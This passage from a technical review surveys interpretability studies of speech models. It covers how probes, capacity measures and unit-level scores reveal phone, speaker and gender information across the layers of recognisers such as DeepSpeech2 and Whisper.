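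Capacity is lowest when the points in each class are unrelated. A flat boundary can separate about two unrelated points per feature, so classes of M such points have a capacity of 2/M. For 50 words with 20 examples each, this baseline is 0.1, so separating the words would take about 500 features.

Capacity depends largely on two properties of the clouds. The radius R is a cloud's size relative to the distance of its centre from the overall average. The dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads, counting only spread that affects the boundary. For ball-shaped clouds that are not very small, the theory's formula comes close to

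$$\frac{P}{N} \approx \frac{1+R^2}{1+R^2 D}$$

With a radius of 1, reducing the dimension from 10 to 5 raises the capacity from 0.18 to 0.33. A network can therefore make classes easier to separate by shrinking their clouds or reducing their dimension. Moving the clouds' centres into less similar directions also helps.

Stephenson and colleagues applied these measures to a DeepSpeech2 recogniser with five recurrent layers. For phones, they used 50 examples of each of 59 TIMIT labels, with the phone in the middle of a one-second clip. Before measuring, they converted each layer's activity into 5,000 random mixtures, each of which drew on the whole layer. The classes remained separable, so they can be read without access to particular units. However, random mixing roughly preserves the distances between points, so the classes would also have remained separable if the layer had consisted of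 perfect phone detectors.

Phone capacity started to rise only after the second convolutional layer. Characters, words and parts of speech also became easier to separate with depth, and by the last layers words had gained much more than phones. For 50 words from LibriSpeech, capacity reached 1.4 times the baseline when measured over the whole clip, which reduced the number of features needed from 500 to about 360. At the best single time step, capacity reached 3.6 times the baseline, and the number of features needed fell to about 140. Both the radius and the dimension of the word clouds shrank, although the recogniser was trained only to output correct letters.

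Speakers, by contrast, became harder to separate in the later recurrent layers of DeepSpeech2, while the early convolutional layers left them equally or slightly more separable. Each speaker's cloud kept the same radius but spread in more directions. In a convolutional network trained to recognise words, speaker separability fell more evenly, at nearly every layer. The training task determines which classes the later layers separate. When the researchers trained the same design to recognise speakers instead, speaker classes became easier to separate and word classes did not.

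The two DeepSpeech2 analyses differ on the early layers. Belinkov and Glass could identify phones best from the input and the first convolution, whereas in the other analysis capacity did not begin to rise until after the second convolution. The time span is a likely reason, because a one-second clip contains about eleven phones, so the cloud for [s] is also spread out by whatever else people said in that second. Both analyses found that phones become easier to separate within the recurrent layers.

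### What untrained networks already contain

A probe may detect phone information that was already in the sound. Stephenson and colleagues controlled for this in their word and speaker analyses by measuring untrained networks, in which word capacity stayed flat from layer to layer. Their phone curves come only from the trained network, and neither study by Belinkov and Glass included an untrained network.

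Chrupała and colleagues showed how much this matters by comparing trained and untrained copies of three networks. One was a transformer recogniser, built from attention blocks like Whisper's encoder. Another was a recurrent recogniser trained on spoken picture captions, and the third was a similar recurrent network that matched the captions to pictures, so it was not a recogniser. Their frame-level probes were linear, and they scored them by relative error reduction:

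$$\text{RER} = \frac{E_{\text{majority}} - E_{\text{probe}}}{E_{\text{majority}}}$$

Here E_majority is the error rate of always guessing the most common phoneme, and E_probe is the probe's error rate. On this scale, the best recurrent layers of the full and light versions of DeepSpeech2 would score about 28% and 33%.

The untrained copies of the two recurrent networks scored nearly as well as the trained ones, but training made a clear difference in the transformer. Chrupała and colleagues attributed this to how each design combines time steps. A recurrent layer with random weights still blends the current sound with the sounds just before it, which can give a linear probe more useful features than the raw input. A transformer layer with random weights blends the whole utterance at once, which removes the local detail.

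DeepSpeech2 is recurrent, so much of the 33.67% could come from the input and the architecture. Random weights make each unit an arbitrary mixture of its inputs, so the phone information in an untrained layer is mostly spread out rather than concentrated in a few units. Readable, widely spread phone information can therefore arise without learning, and finding it is weak evidence that a recogniser has learned a distributed phone code.

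Stronger evidence for learning came from whole utterances. Chrupała and colleagues averaged each layer's activity over an utterance and trained a probe to identify which phonemes had occurred in it. From the first recurrent layer onwards, the probe now did clearly better on trained recurrent networks than on untrained ones. Representational similarity analysis also separated trained from untrained networks when applied to whole utterances, but on single frames it found only weak correlations and barely distinguished the two. The researchers wrote that frame-level probes alone would have led them to conclude that learning had little effect on phonology in recurrent models. They recommended always testing an untrained copy of the network and using more than one method.

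### Shuffled labels and simpler probes

Another control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi B. S. and colleagues (2026) did this at every layer of Gemma-4-12B, which is a general-purpose language model that accepts raw audio, not a dedicated speech recogniser. They trained linear probes for 57 TIMIT phones and tested them on speakers absent from the training data. The F1 score, averaged equally over phones, was 0.04 at the model's input, 0.646 at layer 11 and 0.08 at layer 48, the last. With shuffled labels it stayed near 0.015.

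Shuffling the labels helps rule out flaws in the test, such as phone frequencies that make guessing easy. It does not address the objection about untrained networks, because a probe with shuffled labels would fail on an untrained network too. The input score is more useful here. The input layer contains only a linear transformation of 40 milliseconds of waveform, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.646 must come from processing inside the model. Measuring how much of that rise depends on training would require an untrained copy of the model.

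Another worry is that a powerful probe may work out the phone for itself from information that is present only in a tangled form. The usual reply is to repeat the test with a simpler probe. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) reports such a check on self-supervised models, not recognisers. Removing the probe's hidden layer of 256 units did not change which of the model's layers scored best at any of three stages of training. From the earliest to the latest of these stages, the linear probe's average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.72 on layers 10 to 12 and stayed flat on layers 1 to 3. Comparing stages of training also helps with the baseline problem, because the architecture and the input are the same at each stage.

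*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the direction of a probe's prediction by reconstructing a self-supervised model's activity from phonetic, acoustic and speaker features. A property can be easy to decode from a layer even if it explains little of the layer's activity. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) describes an attempt to remove phonemes from two self-supervised models by regression. Afterwards, a linear probe still identified phonemes more often than the 11.6% achieved by always guessing the most common one. Deleting the average pattern for each phoneme evidently leaves some phoneme information behind, as one would expect if a layer encodes it redundantly.

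### Whisper and other current recognisers

Linear probes can decode much more than phones from Whisper's encoder. Glazer and colleagues averaged the activity of each of Whisper large-v3's 32 encoder layers over time and trained linear probes on the averages. The probes distinguished four English accents with 97.0% accuracy at layer 22 and clean from noisy recordings with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27. They also distinguished pairs of meaning categories, such as fruits and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6% at the last layer.

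The encoder's activity also reflects which words are likely. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic sentences in which an unexpected word sounded like an expected one, as in "white lice". Whisper wrote the more plausible word in 153 of them. Replacing the output of an encoder component with its response to white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of those cases. The output of a phone probe on an upper layer may therefore depend partly on which words were likely.

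The broadest survey of phones is by Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*. They trained linear probes for 39 English phonemes on 24 speech encoders, using more than 50,000 utterances from seven collections. Most of the encoders were transformers, including 12 versions of Whisper, and seven were Conformers, which add a convolution to every attention block. On average, phonemes were easiest to decode 21% of the way through the Conformers and 49% of the way through the transformers. The table gives some of the individual results.

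| Encoder | Type | Depth at which phonemes were easiest to read |
|---|---|---|
| Canary 1B | Conformer | 22% |
| Parakeet 0.6B | Conformer | 34% |
| Whisper small | transformer | 54% |
| Whisper large | transformer | 25% |
| Whisper large-v2 | transformer | 80% |
| Whisper large-v3 | transformer | 60% |
| HuBERT large (self-supervised) | transformer | 0% |

Roll and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture, with the training objective as a secondary influence. For phonemes, the objective may matter more than they suggest. Accuracy peaks at an average of 57% of depth in the 12 Whisper models and 31% in the other five transformers, and three of the self-supervised ones peak earlier than the average Conformer. The three large Whisper models have nearly the same design, yet their peaks range from 25% to 80% of depth. This range could arise if accuracy changed little over many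 layers, because small fluctuations would then determine which layer scored highest.

A linear probe can extract phonemes from layers whose output the recogniser's own decoder cannot turn into words. Glazer and colleagues passed the output of intermediate encoder layers of Whisper large-v3 directly to the decoder. Layers up to 22 mostly produced empty text or isolated punctuation, and only the last two reliably gave fluent, correct transcripts. Yet in the survey by Roll and colleagues, newly trained linear probes read phonemes best at around layer 19. The decoder learned to work only with the final layer's format, so its failure on layer 19 does not mean that later layers do not use the phoneme information there.

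Results for the same model can differ considerably with the probe and the data. *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (Muthu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) probed Whisper small on Mandarin from people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes articulation imprecise. The probe read whole sequences and could combine neighbouring time steps. Phoneme errors fell quickly through the early layers and changed little after layer 6 of 12. At the last layer, the error rate was about 66% for dysarthric speech but only 4% for clear synthetic speech with the same words. A probe can therefore recover almost all phonemes from Whisper's encoder when the speech is clear.

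Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, used the same type of probe on the same Mandarin collection but could not reproduce the plateau, as errors kept falling until layer 10. They also probed Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser with a 24-layer encoder, and added a collection of English words. In all four combinations of model and collection, the lowest error came 83 to 92% of the way through the encoder. Increasing the probe's training set from 6,200 to 33,617 utterances lowered the error at Whisper's last layer by 9.15 percentage points, nearly twice the average reduction across its layers. A study with little training data could therefore make the last layer appear to contain much less phone information than it does. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), Whisper's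 curve departed from the expected plateau when the classes were balanced.

Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds, and Muller and Roberts found that this padding also contains phone information. In a small matched experiment, giving the probe the padded time steps as well as the speech cut its lowest error rate from 88% to 54%. They suggest that attention copies traces of the speech into the padding, but have not tested this. In Qwen3-ASR, by contrast, a single encoder output often has to represent more than one phone, because the encoder produces one output about every 77 milliseconds and 49% of the phones in the Mandarin recordings are shorter than that.

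Muller and Roberts then tested whether the layers where phones are easiest to read are the best ones to adapt to dysarthric speech. They added small trainable components to the lower, middle or upper third of each encoder, or to the whole encoder. On the Mandarin recordings, adapting the upper third worked best for Qwen3-ASR but worst for Whisper small, although phones were easiest to read in the upper third of both.

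## Speaker identity and gender: the case for small sets of units

"Speaker neuron" can mean three things. A unit might be active only when one particular person, say Anna, speaks. It might respond to an attribute that many people share, such as a low pitch or a female voice. Or it might belong to a set of units whose joint activity distinguishes Anna from other people, even though its own activity doesn't identify anyone.

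The evidence is strongest for speaker attributes such as gender and pitch. Researchers have found units linked to both, mostly in self-supervised models, and the clearest test of such units used a model fine-tuned to identify speakers. In one network trained to recognise speakers, a set of units carries voice identity, but it covers at least half of a layer. No study appears to have found a unit specific to one person in a speech recogniser, though the older literature on acoustic models is large and may contain an exception.

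### Ranking units by a probe's weights

Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2021), in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, examined speaker information unit by unit in four networks, none of which is a speech recogniser. Two are convolutional networks with 11,100 units each, one trained to identify Arabic dialects and the other to recognise 1,211 speakers. The other two are self-supervised transformers with 2,304 and 9,216 units, trained to reconstruct hidden stretches of audio.

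They summarised each unit's activity over a whole recording, so its value reflects the voice in general and not any one sound. (Each convolutional filter contributes two such summaries, so 1,000 filters count as 2,000 units.) They then trained a linear probe on all the units at once to predict a property such as gender, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(c_i \mid z_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{c,n} |\theta_{c,n}| \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{c,n} \theta_{c,n}^2$$

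Here z_i lists the unit values for recording i, c_i is that recording's label, and θ_{c,n} is the weight that connects unit n to class c. The λ₁ penalty pushes weights towards zero and so favours a few units. The λ₂ penalty spreads weight over units that carry the same information. Both penalties were zero or tiny (10⁻⁵), and the choice did not significantly affect where the top units lay.

Units are ranked by the absolute value of their weights. For each class, units are selected from the largest weight down until they account for a chosen share of the total absolute weight. With weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, the first two units account for 80%. Chowdhury and colleagues began with a share of 0.1% and raised it step by step, adding each newly selected unit to the end of the list.

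A unit's probe weight does not directly measure how strongly the unit is tuned. If two units carry identical information, the probe can split the weight between them, which lowers both in the ranking. A unit with a small range of values needs a larger weight to have the same effect, so differences in scale between layers can affect the ranking unless the researcher removes them first.

As a check, the researchers set 80% of the units to zero without retraining the gender probe. In the dialect network, accuracy was 98.23% with the top 20% of units, 98.06% with a random 20%, and 53.36% with the bottom 20%. The low figure does not establish that the bottom units contain nothing about gender, because the test is partly circular. Those units rank at the bottom because the probe gives them little weight, so it could hardly use them whatever they contained.

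The minimal-set procedure avoids this problem by training a new probe on the selected units alone. It tests the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50% and 75% of units to find a set that gives probe accuracy within one percentage point of that obtained with all units.

Two control tasks tested whether a probe could succeed without information from the network. The gender probe scored 98.20% on the dialect network's activity and 68.14% when random numbers replaced that activity. Always guessing the more common gender would score 56.70%. With randomly assigned labels, the probe scored about 55%. The reported figures imply a score below 30% for the speaker network with random labels, which is oddly low for a choice between two, so the random-label control is hard to interpret. Neither control used an untrained network, and a probe might well identify gender from one too.

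### Gender in chosen and random sets

The table gives the results for gender. The last two rows show the accuracy of probes retrained on the selected units only.

| | Dialect network | Speaker network | Small transformer | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 98.20% | 96.79% | 99.16% | 98.14% |
| Size of minimal set | 5% (555 units) | 50% (5,550) | 15% (346) | 10% (922) |
| Top-ranked set of that size | 98.68% | 96.54% | 98.32% | 98.14% |
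| Random set of that size | 94.65% | 95.28% | 97.44% | 87.99% |

In the dialect network, the top 555 units identified gender slightly better than all 11,100 did, but 555 units picked at random still reached 94.65% accuracy. Only about 28 of those would be in the top set by chance, so either a few dozen good units are enough or many units outside the top set also carry information about gender. Either way, no particular set of 555 units is necessary for identifying gender, so calling the top set "the gender units" would be misleading.

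Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that gender is redundantly available throughout most of the networks. It is unevenly distributed, though, and the ranking does pick out better units. The error rate with the random set was four times that with the top set in the dialect network (5.35% against 1.32%) and over six times in the large transformer (12.01% against 1.86%). About 84% of the dialect network's top 555 units are in its last two layers, which have only 19% of its units.

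The 50% figure for the speaker network is less trustworthy. When Chowdhury and colleagues kept the original probe and set all but the top 20% of units to zero, the probe scored 97.58%, higher than with all units. They suggest that this network uses more units for gender because gender helps to distinguish speakers, but the larger minimal set may have more to do with retraining the probe than with how the network stores gender.

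Some gender information may also result from imbalances in the training data. A dialect network can use gender as a clue to dialect whenever the proportion of women differs between dialects. Women made up less than a third of the speakers in the dialect network's data. The researchers trained two further versions on four dialects, one with the natural mix of men and women and one with a balanced mix. Gender was harder to identify from the upper layers of the balanced version.

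### Voice identity within one layer

Gender has only two labels in these data sets, but recognizing voice identity requires telling any two people apart. To rank units for identity, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a probe to identify 118 speakers. They then tested the selected units on verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, by measuring the cosine similarity between the units' activity for each recording. The score is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the proportion of different-speaker pairs wrongly accepted equals the proportion of same-speaker pairs wrongly rejected.

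Only the speaker network was good at this, and only in its final layers. On English, the best layer of each of the other three networks had an error rate between 22% and 32%. The speaker network's last layer has 600 units, with these results:

| Language | Share of units kept | All 600 units | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75% | 6.81% | 6.96% | 6.96% | 7.05% |
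| Chinese | 50% | 5.47% | 6.06% | 6.56% | 6.10% |
| Russian | 50% | 4.05% | 4.59% | 4.41% | 4.93% |

The identical English scores for top and random units are weak evidence for a distributed code, because the sets overlap heavily. Each contains 450 of the 600 units, so any two share at least 300, and a random set would share about 338 with the top set. If only 100 units carried a speaker's identity, a random set would still include about 75 of them.

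The Chinese and Russian results are more informative because the top and bottom halves of the layer share no units. In Chinese, the two halves have almost the same error rates, 6.06% and 6.10%, so two separate groups of 300 units can distinguish speakers about equally well. This would not happen if the network had one dedicated unit per speaker, or one compact group for voices in general.

Selection made a bigger difference in one of the self-supervised transformers. In English, the eleventh layer of the large transformer had an error rate of 32.31% with all 768 units, 26.64% with the top 5% (about 38 units), and 34.11% with a random 5%. In Russian, the top 10% lowered the error rate from 16.27% to 9.09%. Cosine similarity uses every unit it is given, so dropping those that vary with the words or the recording can help. The advantage disappeared in Chinese, where a random 5% did slightly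 better than the top 5%. Even in English, an error rate of 26.64% is far too high for identifying people reliably.

In the speaker network, about 40% of the voice-identity units were also gender units. This figure must come from selections smaller than the minimal sets, because the minimal gender set includes about 494 of the last layer's 600 units and would have to share at least 344 units with a voice-identity set of 450, or 76% of that set. The 40% is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the selections, since two random halves of a layer would share about half their units by chance. Some sharing is plausible, because knowing a speaker's gender rules out about half of the candidates.

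### Units linked to women's or men's voices

Chowdhury and colleagues chose units that were useful to a probe. In a 2024 study of self-supervised models, Lin and colleagues instead looked directly for units that were active when women or men spoke. Their main model was MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT that takes a spectrogram as input. They examined the 3,072 units in the middle layer of each block's feed-forward network.

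They used their top-1% rule to link units to phones separately for female and male speakers. N_female is the set of units linked to at least 80% of phones when women speak, and N_male is the equivalent set for men. The units assigned to women are then

$$G_{\text{female}} = N_{\text{female}} \setminus N_{\text{male}}$$

If N_female contains units 3, 8 and 21, and N_male contains units 8 and 40, then units 3 and 21 are female units and unit 40 is a male unit. Unit 8 is excluded because it is active for both. Requiring a link to 80% of phones helps exclude units that respond to a particular sound rather than to the speaker's voice.

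In MelHuBERT, hidden-unit activity differed most clearly between female and male speakers in the first two layers and the last. The middle layers, where phones formed the tightest groups, had far fewer gender units. Fine-tuning the model to identify speakers made the gender and pitch groups much more distinct, while fine-tuning it to recognise phones did not noticeably sharpen the phone groups. In wav2vec 2.0, another self-supervised model, the separation by gender and pitch was weak.

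Lin and colleagues then tested whether the model relies on these units. In the version fine-tuned to identify speakers, they removed either the male or the female units by setting their outgoing weights to zero. The table shows how much the speaker identification error rose, in percentage points.

| | Rise in error for men | Rise in error for women |
|---|---|---|
| Male units removed | 22.43 | 2.24 |
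| Female units removed | 4.10 | 18.58 |

This is the best evidence that a set of units selected for a speaker attribute matters to a speech network. General damage to the model would probably have affected both groups, but each removal harmed the targeted group at least four and a half times as much as the other. The test removed whole sets, so it does not show that any single unit is important. It also measured errors in identifying the speaker, not the speaker's gender, so the female units may carry details that distinguish one woman from another. Because gender and pitch units overlap, removing a set of high-pitch units could produce similar results.

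### From two genders to many speakers

Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their method might find the units for a specific person, so that an engineer could erase that person from a model for privacy. They left this to future work. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explained in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* that speaker names would not work well as labels, because the set-difference rule leaves fewer units as the number of groups grows.

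A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose that a unit passes the threshold for any given group with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that it passes for exactly one of n groups is

$$n\,q\,(1-q)^{n-1}$$

With q = 0.2, this is 32% for two groups but only about one in 200 million for 100 groups. Real units do not behave independently, and a unit tuned to Anna alone would still count. But a unit that responds to Anna and to two other people who sound like her would not count for any of them. A shortage of units under this rule therefore does not prove that the model lacks units with a strong preference for certain voices. Lin and colleagues found the shortage using clusters of speech sounds, not individual speakers. With 39 or 100 clusters, few units outside the first and last layers met the rule.

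For this reason they clustered recordings by i-vector, a list of numbers that summarises the voice in a recording and needs no speaker labels. They used only two clusters, which turned out to be 97.23% male and 89.82% female, so these "speaker" clusters are close to gender labels. They also divided the frames into three groups by sound, roughly vowels, consonants and a mixture, and kept a unit for a voice cluster only if it was active for that cluster in all three sound groups.

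Next, they removed all units except those linked to one of the voice or sound clusters. This left an average of 867 of the 3,072 units per layer in MelHuBERT and 780 in wav2vec 2.0. For comparison, they cut the models to the same average size by removing the units with the smallest weights. The table gives the speaker identification accuracy.

| | MelHuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 63.96% | 75.18% |
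| Units with the smallest weights removed | 54.08% | 63.42% |
| Units selected by the 2024 method protected | 58.27% | 66.05% |
| Only the cluster units kept | 62.96% | 70.67% |

A little over a quarter of MelHuBERT's units can therefore support speaker identification almost as well as the full set. However, these units are not specific to speaker identity, since they also raised MelHuBERT's accuracy at recognising a speaker's intent from 72.24% to 82.64%.

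When the researchers pruned MelHuBERT gradually instead, speaker identification accuracy was 52.66% with both kinds of unit protected. It fell to 49.86% when they stopped protecting the voice-cluster units, and to 48.84% when they stopped protecting the sound-cluster units. Units for broad classes of sound mattered slightly more for identifying speakers than units for broad classes of voice. This makes sense if people differ in how they pronounce particular sounds as well as in their overall pitch and tone. The effects are small, though, and ordinary gradual pruning reached 51.04% without protecting any units.

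### Directions and learned features

Models can also encode speaker information compactly in directions that do not line up with any single unit. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged the activity of self-supervised models over each recording, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the recordings differed most. In the sixth layer of WavLM, the first direction matched pitch and gender best, the second matched loudness and speaking rate, and the fourth matched the second formant.

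They tested these directions by changing the activity and turning it back into sound. To every frame x they added a multiple of the direction v, scaled by its standard deviation σ:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

Moving along the first direction changed the average pitch of the resulting speech from about 100 to 300 hertz but changed its loudness by only about 5 decibels. Moving along the second changed the loudness from 40 to 70 decibels. The method did not work for the first formant, which did not change systematically with its best-matching direction. The matching also relied on small, hand-picked sets of recordings from ten speakers each.

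The first direction may involve every unit in the layer, so it is not evidence that individual units are tuned to pitch. The experiment also changed pitch and gender together, so it does not identify a separate direction for gender.

In an informal experiment on Whisper tiny, a sparse autoencoder failed to isolate gender. The autoencoder had three times as many features as the last encoder layer's 384 dimensions. A classifier that used the top few features for gender recognised almost none of the women's voices. This result is better evidence about this autoencoder than about Whisper, because the experiment covered a single layer and the code was not very sparse, with only 48% of the features at zero on the test examples.

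*AudioSAE* had more success with Whisper small and HuBERT. The researchers ranked 6,144 features by Fisher score, which compares the distance between two classes with the spread inside them. About 10 to 150 features were enough for two-class tasks, such as identifying gender or telling clean speech from noisy speech, but the researchers had to suppress about 2,000 to remove the information completely. Both numbers are compatible with a redundant code, in which a few features are sufficient but so are many other sets, and a classifier fails only when all of them are suppressed.

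The larger number also depends on the classifier. In a similar test on spoken vowels in HuBERT, a classifier with a penalty on large weights failed after 160 to 400 features were removed, while one without the penalty failed only after more than 1,000 were removed. *AudioSAE* did not test whether features can distinguish individual speakers.

### Speaker information in recognisers

The closest examples of speaker-tuned units in recognisers are the many shallow filters in Jasper that show a gender skew, though this skew may only reflect pitch. Engineers can adapt a recogniser to one person by rescaling its units, but this does not show that any unit was tuned to that person beforehand.

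Most other evidence from recognisers concerns whole layers. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes for gender on each encoder layer of Whisper large-v3, and the best probe, at layer 25 of 32, reached 94.6% accuracy. They also prompted Qwen2-Audio, a language model that uses the same encoder, to state the speaker's gender in text, and it was right 87.8% of the time.

Training a network to transcribe speech tends to reduce speaker information near the output, which is consistent with speakers becoming less separable across the layers of DeepSpeech2. *Beyond Decodability* compares three versions of wav2vec 2.0. Speaker probes became less accurate towards the later layers of the version fine-tuned for speech recognition, but more accurate in the original version and in one fine-tuned to identify speakers. In the original version, probes at the best layer for each task scored 94.5% for speakers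 and 70.3% for phones. Scores for tasks with different labels are not directly comparable, so this gap does not mean that speakers shape a layer's activity more than phones do.

In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) examined two recognisers made by fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They erased gender from each layer in turn with a method that makes the average activity for women and men identical. With two classes, this requires removing only one direction, which may involve every unit in the layer. The accuracy of linear probes for gender then fell nearly to chance. In the early layers, the next step of processing restored most of the gender information, because some of it had survived in a form that linear probes cannot detect. It did not return in the last two layers.

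Erasing gender information throughout wav2vec 2.0 barely changed its word error rate, which rose from 2.76% to 2.77% on audiobooks and from 23.96% to 24.18% on TIMIT. HuBERT's error rate rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90% on audiobooks and from 19.23% to 21.57% on TIMIT. Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight in most cases, but for HuBERT on audiobooks it is a relative increase of 40%. The direction that separates women from men in HuBERT probably also carries information useful for transcription.

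They also found that gender information can be concentrated at a few points in time. They trained separate probes on ten evenly spaced moments of each recording. In the last four layers of both recognisers, probes on the eight middle moments were near chance, while those on the first and last moments still worked well. The first and last moments often contain silence, so attention must have moved the information there from the speech. Before fine-tuning, the probes on the middle moments did much better, especially in wav2vec 2.0. In these layers, a small set of time steps therefore carries gender, and averaging each unit over the recording would hide this.

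Whisper has a similar pattern. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) describes a separate gender probe for each position in the last encoder layer. The probes' scores start high, drop while the person is speaking, and then return to about the initial level. The better the probes could detect gender, the smaller the gap was between Whisper's error rates for women and men. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the assumption that a recogniser performs more equally across speakers when it encodes less information about them.

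### When the output depends on gender

A transcript of "I was born in Rome" is the same for every speaker, but a French translation requires *né* for a man and *née* for a woman. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) used such sentences to test three speech translation models. One was a traditional encoder-decoder trained on speech translation. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, a component that compresses the encoder's output.

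Because gender information can be concentrated at a few moments, they trained a probe that learns which time steps to use. It gives each step's activity h_t a weight a_t by comparing it with a learned query q, and then classifies the weighted sum:

$$a_t = \operatorname{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{q^\top W_K h_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o = \sum_t a_t\, W_V h_t$$

d is the number of units, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The table shows the probe's average F1 score on the final speech representation and how often the translation used the right grammatical gender for the speaker. The figures are averages over translation into Spanish, French and Italian.

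| Model | Gender probe (F1) | Correct for women | Correct for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 94.64 | 78.53% | 92.25% |
| ZeroSwot | 61.36 | 50.69% | 74.90% |
| SeamlessM4T | 53.95 | 14.33% | 90.25% |

The adapters removed much of the information about the speaker's gender. Before the adapter, the probe's score was 89.61 for ZeroSwot and 68.47 for SeamlessM4T. Without a usable cue from the voice, SeamlessM4T mostly chose the masculine form, so it was right for nearly all men but few women.

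Across the three models and three languages, the probe's score predicted the accuracy of grammatical gender almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Fucci and colleagues take this as support for the idea that translation models use the speaker's voice when the words don't indicate gender. But the nine points come from only three models, which also differ in design and training data. And because the probe uses the whole layer, the result doesn't show whether the encoder-decoder relies on a few gender-tuned units or on a direction that involves all of them.

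## Unit scores and probes compared on the same layers

A layer can encode phones and speakers perfectly without containing a unit for either. Suppose that one unit outputs 1 for [s] and 0 for any other phone, while another outputs 1 when Anna speaks and 0 when anyone else does. Call their outputs p and a. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives two new units:

$$u = \frac{p + a}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a - p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

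| Sound and speaker | p | a | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another phone, another speaker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [s], another speaker | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Another phone, Anna | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| [s], Anna | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The best threshold on either u or v alone detects [s] correctly in three of the four cases. On u, a threshold of 1 misses the [s] of other speakers, and a threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepts Anna's other phones. But a linear probe using both can recover p exactly, as (u − v)/√2.

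If the four cases are equally common, the original phone unit has an AUC of 1 for [s], and u has an AUC of 0.875. The mean-activity ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. Unit u gets the same scores for Anna as for [s], so a researcher would probably call it polysemantic, although the layer has lost no information.

A linear probe on a whole layer also gives the same output after a rotation if its weights are rotated to match. Adjusting the weights can offset any reversible mixing of the units, but a rotation also keeps the sum of the squared weights the same, so a penalty on that sum doesn't affect the result. A penalty on absolute weights does affect it, because it favours probes that use few units. In the example, the absolute weights for [s] add up to 1 before the rotation and 1.41 after it. Rotations also preserve the distances between points, so nearest-neighbour classification and clustering by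 straight-line distance give the same results.

An experimenter can test whether a network's own units are special by rotating the recorded activity at random and scoring the new units. In a layer of 1,000 units, each new unit would typically contain about 3% of the original [s] unit's output, mixed with the outputs of the other 999. If the best selectivity scores hardly changed, the original units would be no better aligned with phones than random directions.

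### Why some layers favour single units

A recogniser, unlike a linear probe, usually applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Suppose two units have inputs of 1 and −1, and the function replaces negative values with zero. The outputs are 1 and 0. If the same rotation comes before the function, the inputs become 0 and −1.41, and both outputs are 0. The later layers then cannot distinguish this input from any other that gives two zeros.

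Rotating the inputs to such a layer therefore changes what the network computes. Training may favor aligning a feature with a unit, because the network can then suppress that feature without affecting others, but some units may still have no simple meaning. This reason for alignment does not apply to the residual stream of a transformer.

Two studies of "layer 8" in a transformer may have measured activations at different points in the block. Lin and colleagues scored the units between a block's two feed-forward steps, just after the nonlinear function. They note that layer-wise studies usually use the output of the second step, which typically has far fewer coordinates. Tuned units are more likely at the point Lin and colleagues chose, although a probe could identify phones just as easily from the block's output.

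### Networks with both kinds of analysis

Researchers have studied several speech networks at both the unit level and the layer level. The table gives one unit-level and one layer-level result for each. For the acoustic model, the layer-level result comes from the close replication by Räsänen and colleagues. The dialect network and MelHuBERT are not speech recognisers.

| Network and study | Single units or small sets | Whole layer |
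|---|---|---|
| Acoustic model, Nagamine and colleagues | Nodes selective for phonetic features in all 5 hidden layers | Phone classification up to 11% better in deeper layers |
| French phone recogniser, Pellegrini and Mouysset | 1 first-layer filter follows the first formant of vowels | Match between clusters and phones rises from 34% to 74% |
| Letter recogniser, Krug and Stober | 5 layer-2 filters together prefer the formants of /ae/ | Phoneme cluster score peaks at layer 9 of 11 |
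| Dialect network, Chowdhury and colleagues | Gender accuracy of 98.68% from the top 5% of units, 94.65% from a random 5% | 98.20% from all units |
| MelHuBERT, Lin and colleagues | Phones' activation patterns form the tightest groups at layer 8 | Clusters match phones best at layers 5 to 8 of the related model HuBERT |

Unit scores and probes both show phone information in early layers, and in networks trained on phone labels, both show it becoming clearer with depth. Their results agree much less on how informative any single unit is, partly because of what the researchers averaged before computing a score.

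### Average responses and single examples

Räsänen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they calculated both measures from the same layers and test inputs. They kept only inputs in which at least 10 of the 11 frames belonged to one phone, so both measures used inputs with few phone boundaries. In the network trained on labels, nearest-neighbour classification improved with depth, but the mutual information between single nodes and phones did not increase.

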